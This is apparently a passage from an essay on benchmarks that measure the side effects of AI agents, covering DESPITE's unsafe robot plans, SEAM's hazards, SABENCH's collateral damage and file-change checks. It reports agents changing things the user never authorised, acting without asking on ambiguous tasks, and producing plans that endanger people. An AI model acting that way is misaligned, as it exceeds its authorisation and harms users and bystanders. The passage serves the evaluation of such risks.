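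The models were right 97.5% to 100% of the time when the action changed nothing, but all of them did far worse when it changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the full new state in 22% of cases with one or two changes, 8.5% with three to six, and 4% with seven to twelve. One wrong value makes the whole prediction wrong, and the models may not be given the information to predict some values, such as the time on a clock. The scores therefore understate how much the models understand, but a verifier that relied on such predictions would need the complete list of changes.

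*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) also found completeness to be a weakness. The four models it tested, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, were better at working out the result of a given move than at listing every legal move.

### Dangers the instructions don't mention

Those tests supply the rules for what each action does, but in DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 robot planning tasks, the model has to infer which actions are dangerous. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has to put down a knife when a child is near the table. Leaving the knife on the table and putting it in a drawer both achieve the goal. The model is given the fact "child near table" but no rule that connects it to the knife.

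A program then checks the plan against hidden rules. Each dangerous action has a condition, and a counter d goes up whenever the plan takes the action while the condition is true. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with d still at zero. The researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks, with these results among the best planners:

| Model | Plans that reach the goal | Share of those that are safe |
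|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | about 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 90% | 48.2% |

To separate awareness of danger from skill at planning, Zhang and colleagues also ran every plan as if each action's preconditions were met, and checked only whether it triggered a danger. They found that

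share of safe, successful plans ≈ share of successful plans × share that avoid danger

Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised the first factor by about 27 percentage points but the second by only 4.5. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

Harm to bystanders and surrounding objects is the subject closest to the frame problem. At least one model produced an unsafe plan 74.1% of the time when a task endangered nearby objects or the environment, compared with 65.2% when it endangered a person. Adding between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to a task lowered the share of safe, successful plans by an average of 18.6 percentage points.

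The failure rates partly reflect the researchers' choice of 1,044 difficult tasks. Some of the dangers are also debatable, such as a robot interrupting a church service to make a delivery. The test is easier in one respect, because the description always contains the clue. A language model drafted the hidden rules and people reviewed them, so a plan counts as safe if it does harm in a way the rules don't cover.

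*SEAM* (2026) tests computer-operating agents on everyday hazards such as allergies and medication interactions. The instructions don't mention the hazard, and an agent can recognise it only by combining two facts that are harmless separately. According to the paper's full title, the agents know the harm "between screens" but still commit it.

### Checking every change an agent makes

Some benchmarks can catch unrequested changes without anyone listing them first. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks with simulated email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies which changes the user has authorised. When the agent has finished, a program replays its successful changes on the starting state, checks whether the goal was met, and computes

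collateral damage = changes made − changes authorised

For example, a user might ask the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. If the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket, the comment is collateral damage. The authorised set works like a program's frame condition, and any change outside it counts as collateral damage, even if nobody expected it. In 45 ambiguous tasks the set is empty, because the agent should ask a question before changing anything.

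| Model | Met the goal | Caused collateral damage | Acted without asking on ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| GLM-5 | 89.0% | 11.9% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 12.4% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5% | 17.4% | 33.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.6% | 18.4% | 37.8% |
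| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 18.9% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% |

Overall, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also caused collateral damage. That figure includes ambiguous tasks, where an agent can meet the goal without doing anything. On the other 156 tasks, the rate was 4.1%, which is low for a single task but adds up for an agent that does hundreds a day. Changing an item linked to others, such as a recurring meeting, caused damage about twice as often as changing one that stood alone. The models tested are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better.

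Other tests compare the state itself before and after. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a program checks whether the files in an agent's working directory have the expected contents and permissions, including on tasks with hidden side effects. The general method is simple. If L is the set of everything stored in the environment, the program finds

{ℓ in L : value′(ℓ) ≠ value(ℓ)}

and removes the changes that the task allows. With a million records, this takes a million comparisons and no knowledge of what might go wrong.

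The method works because L is finite and the simulator records all of it, like the closed memory that makes program proofs possible. A greenhouse provides only a few sensor readings. A simulator can also run the same night with and without the plan to separate the plan's effects from natural change, which a grower cannot do.

Even on a computer, some harm does not appear as an unauthorised change. An agent can order a meal exactly as instructed for someone who is allergic to it, a kind of hazard that SEAM covers. An agent can also slow down other programs without changing their files. *ClashBench* (2026) tests for this general kind of interference, where an agent succeeds at the expense of other useful work on the same machine. If an agent emails the wrong customer, SABENCH records that the message left the office but not what the customer does next.

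None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can point out that a description lacks an important variable. DESPITE gives the model the fact about the child, and SEAM's agents can find both facts on their screens. A language model may well be able to say that burners without flues can give off carbon monoxide, and asking one to review the greenhouse model would take little effort. But a benchmark for missing variables would need an answer key, which could include only the omissions its creators had thought of.
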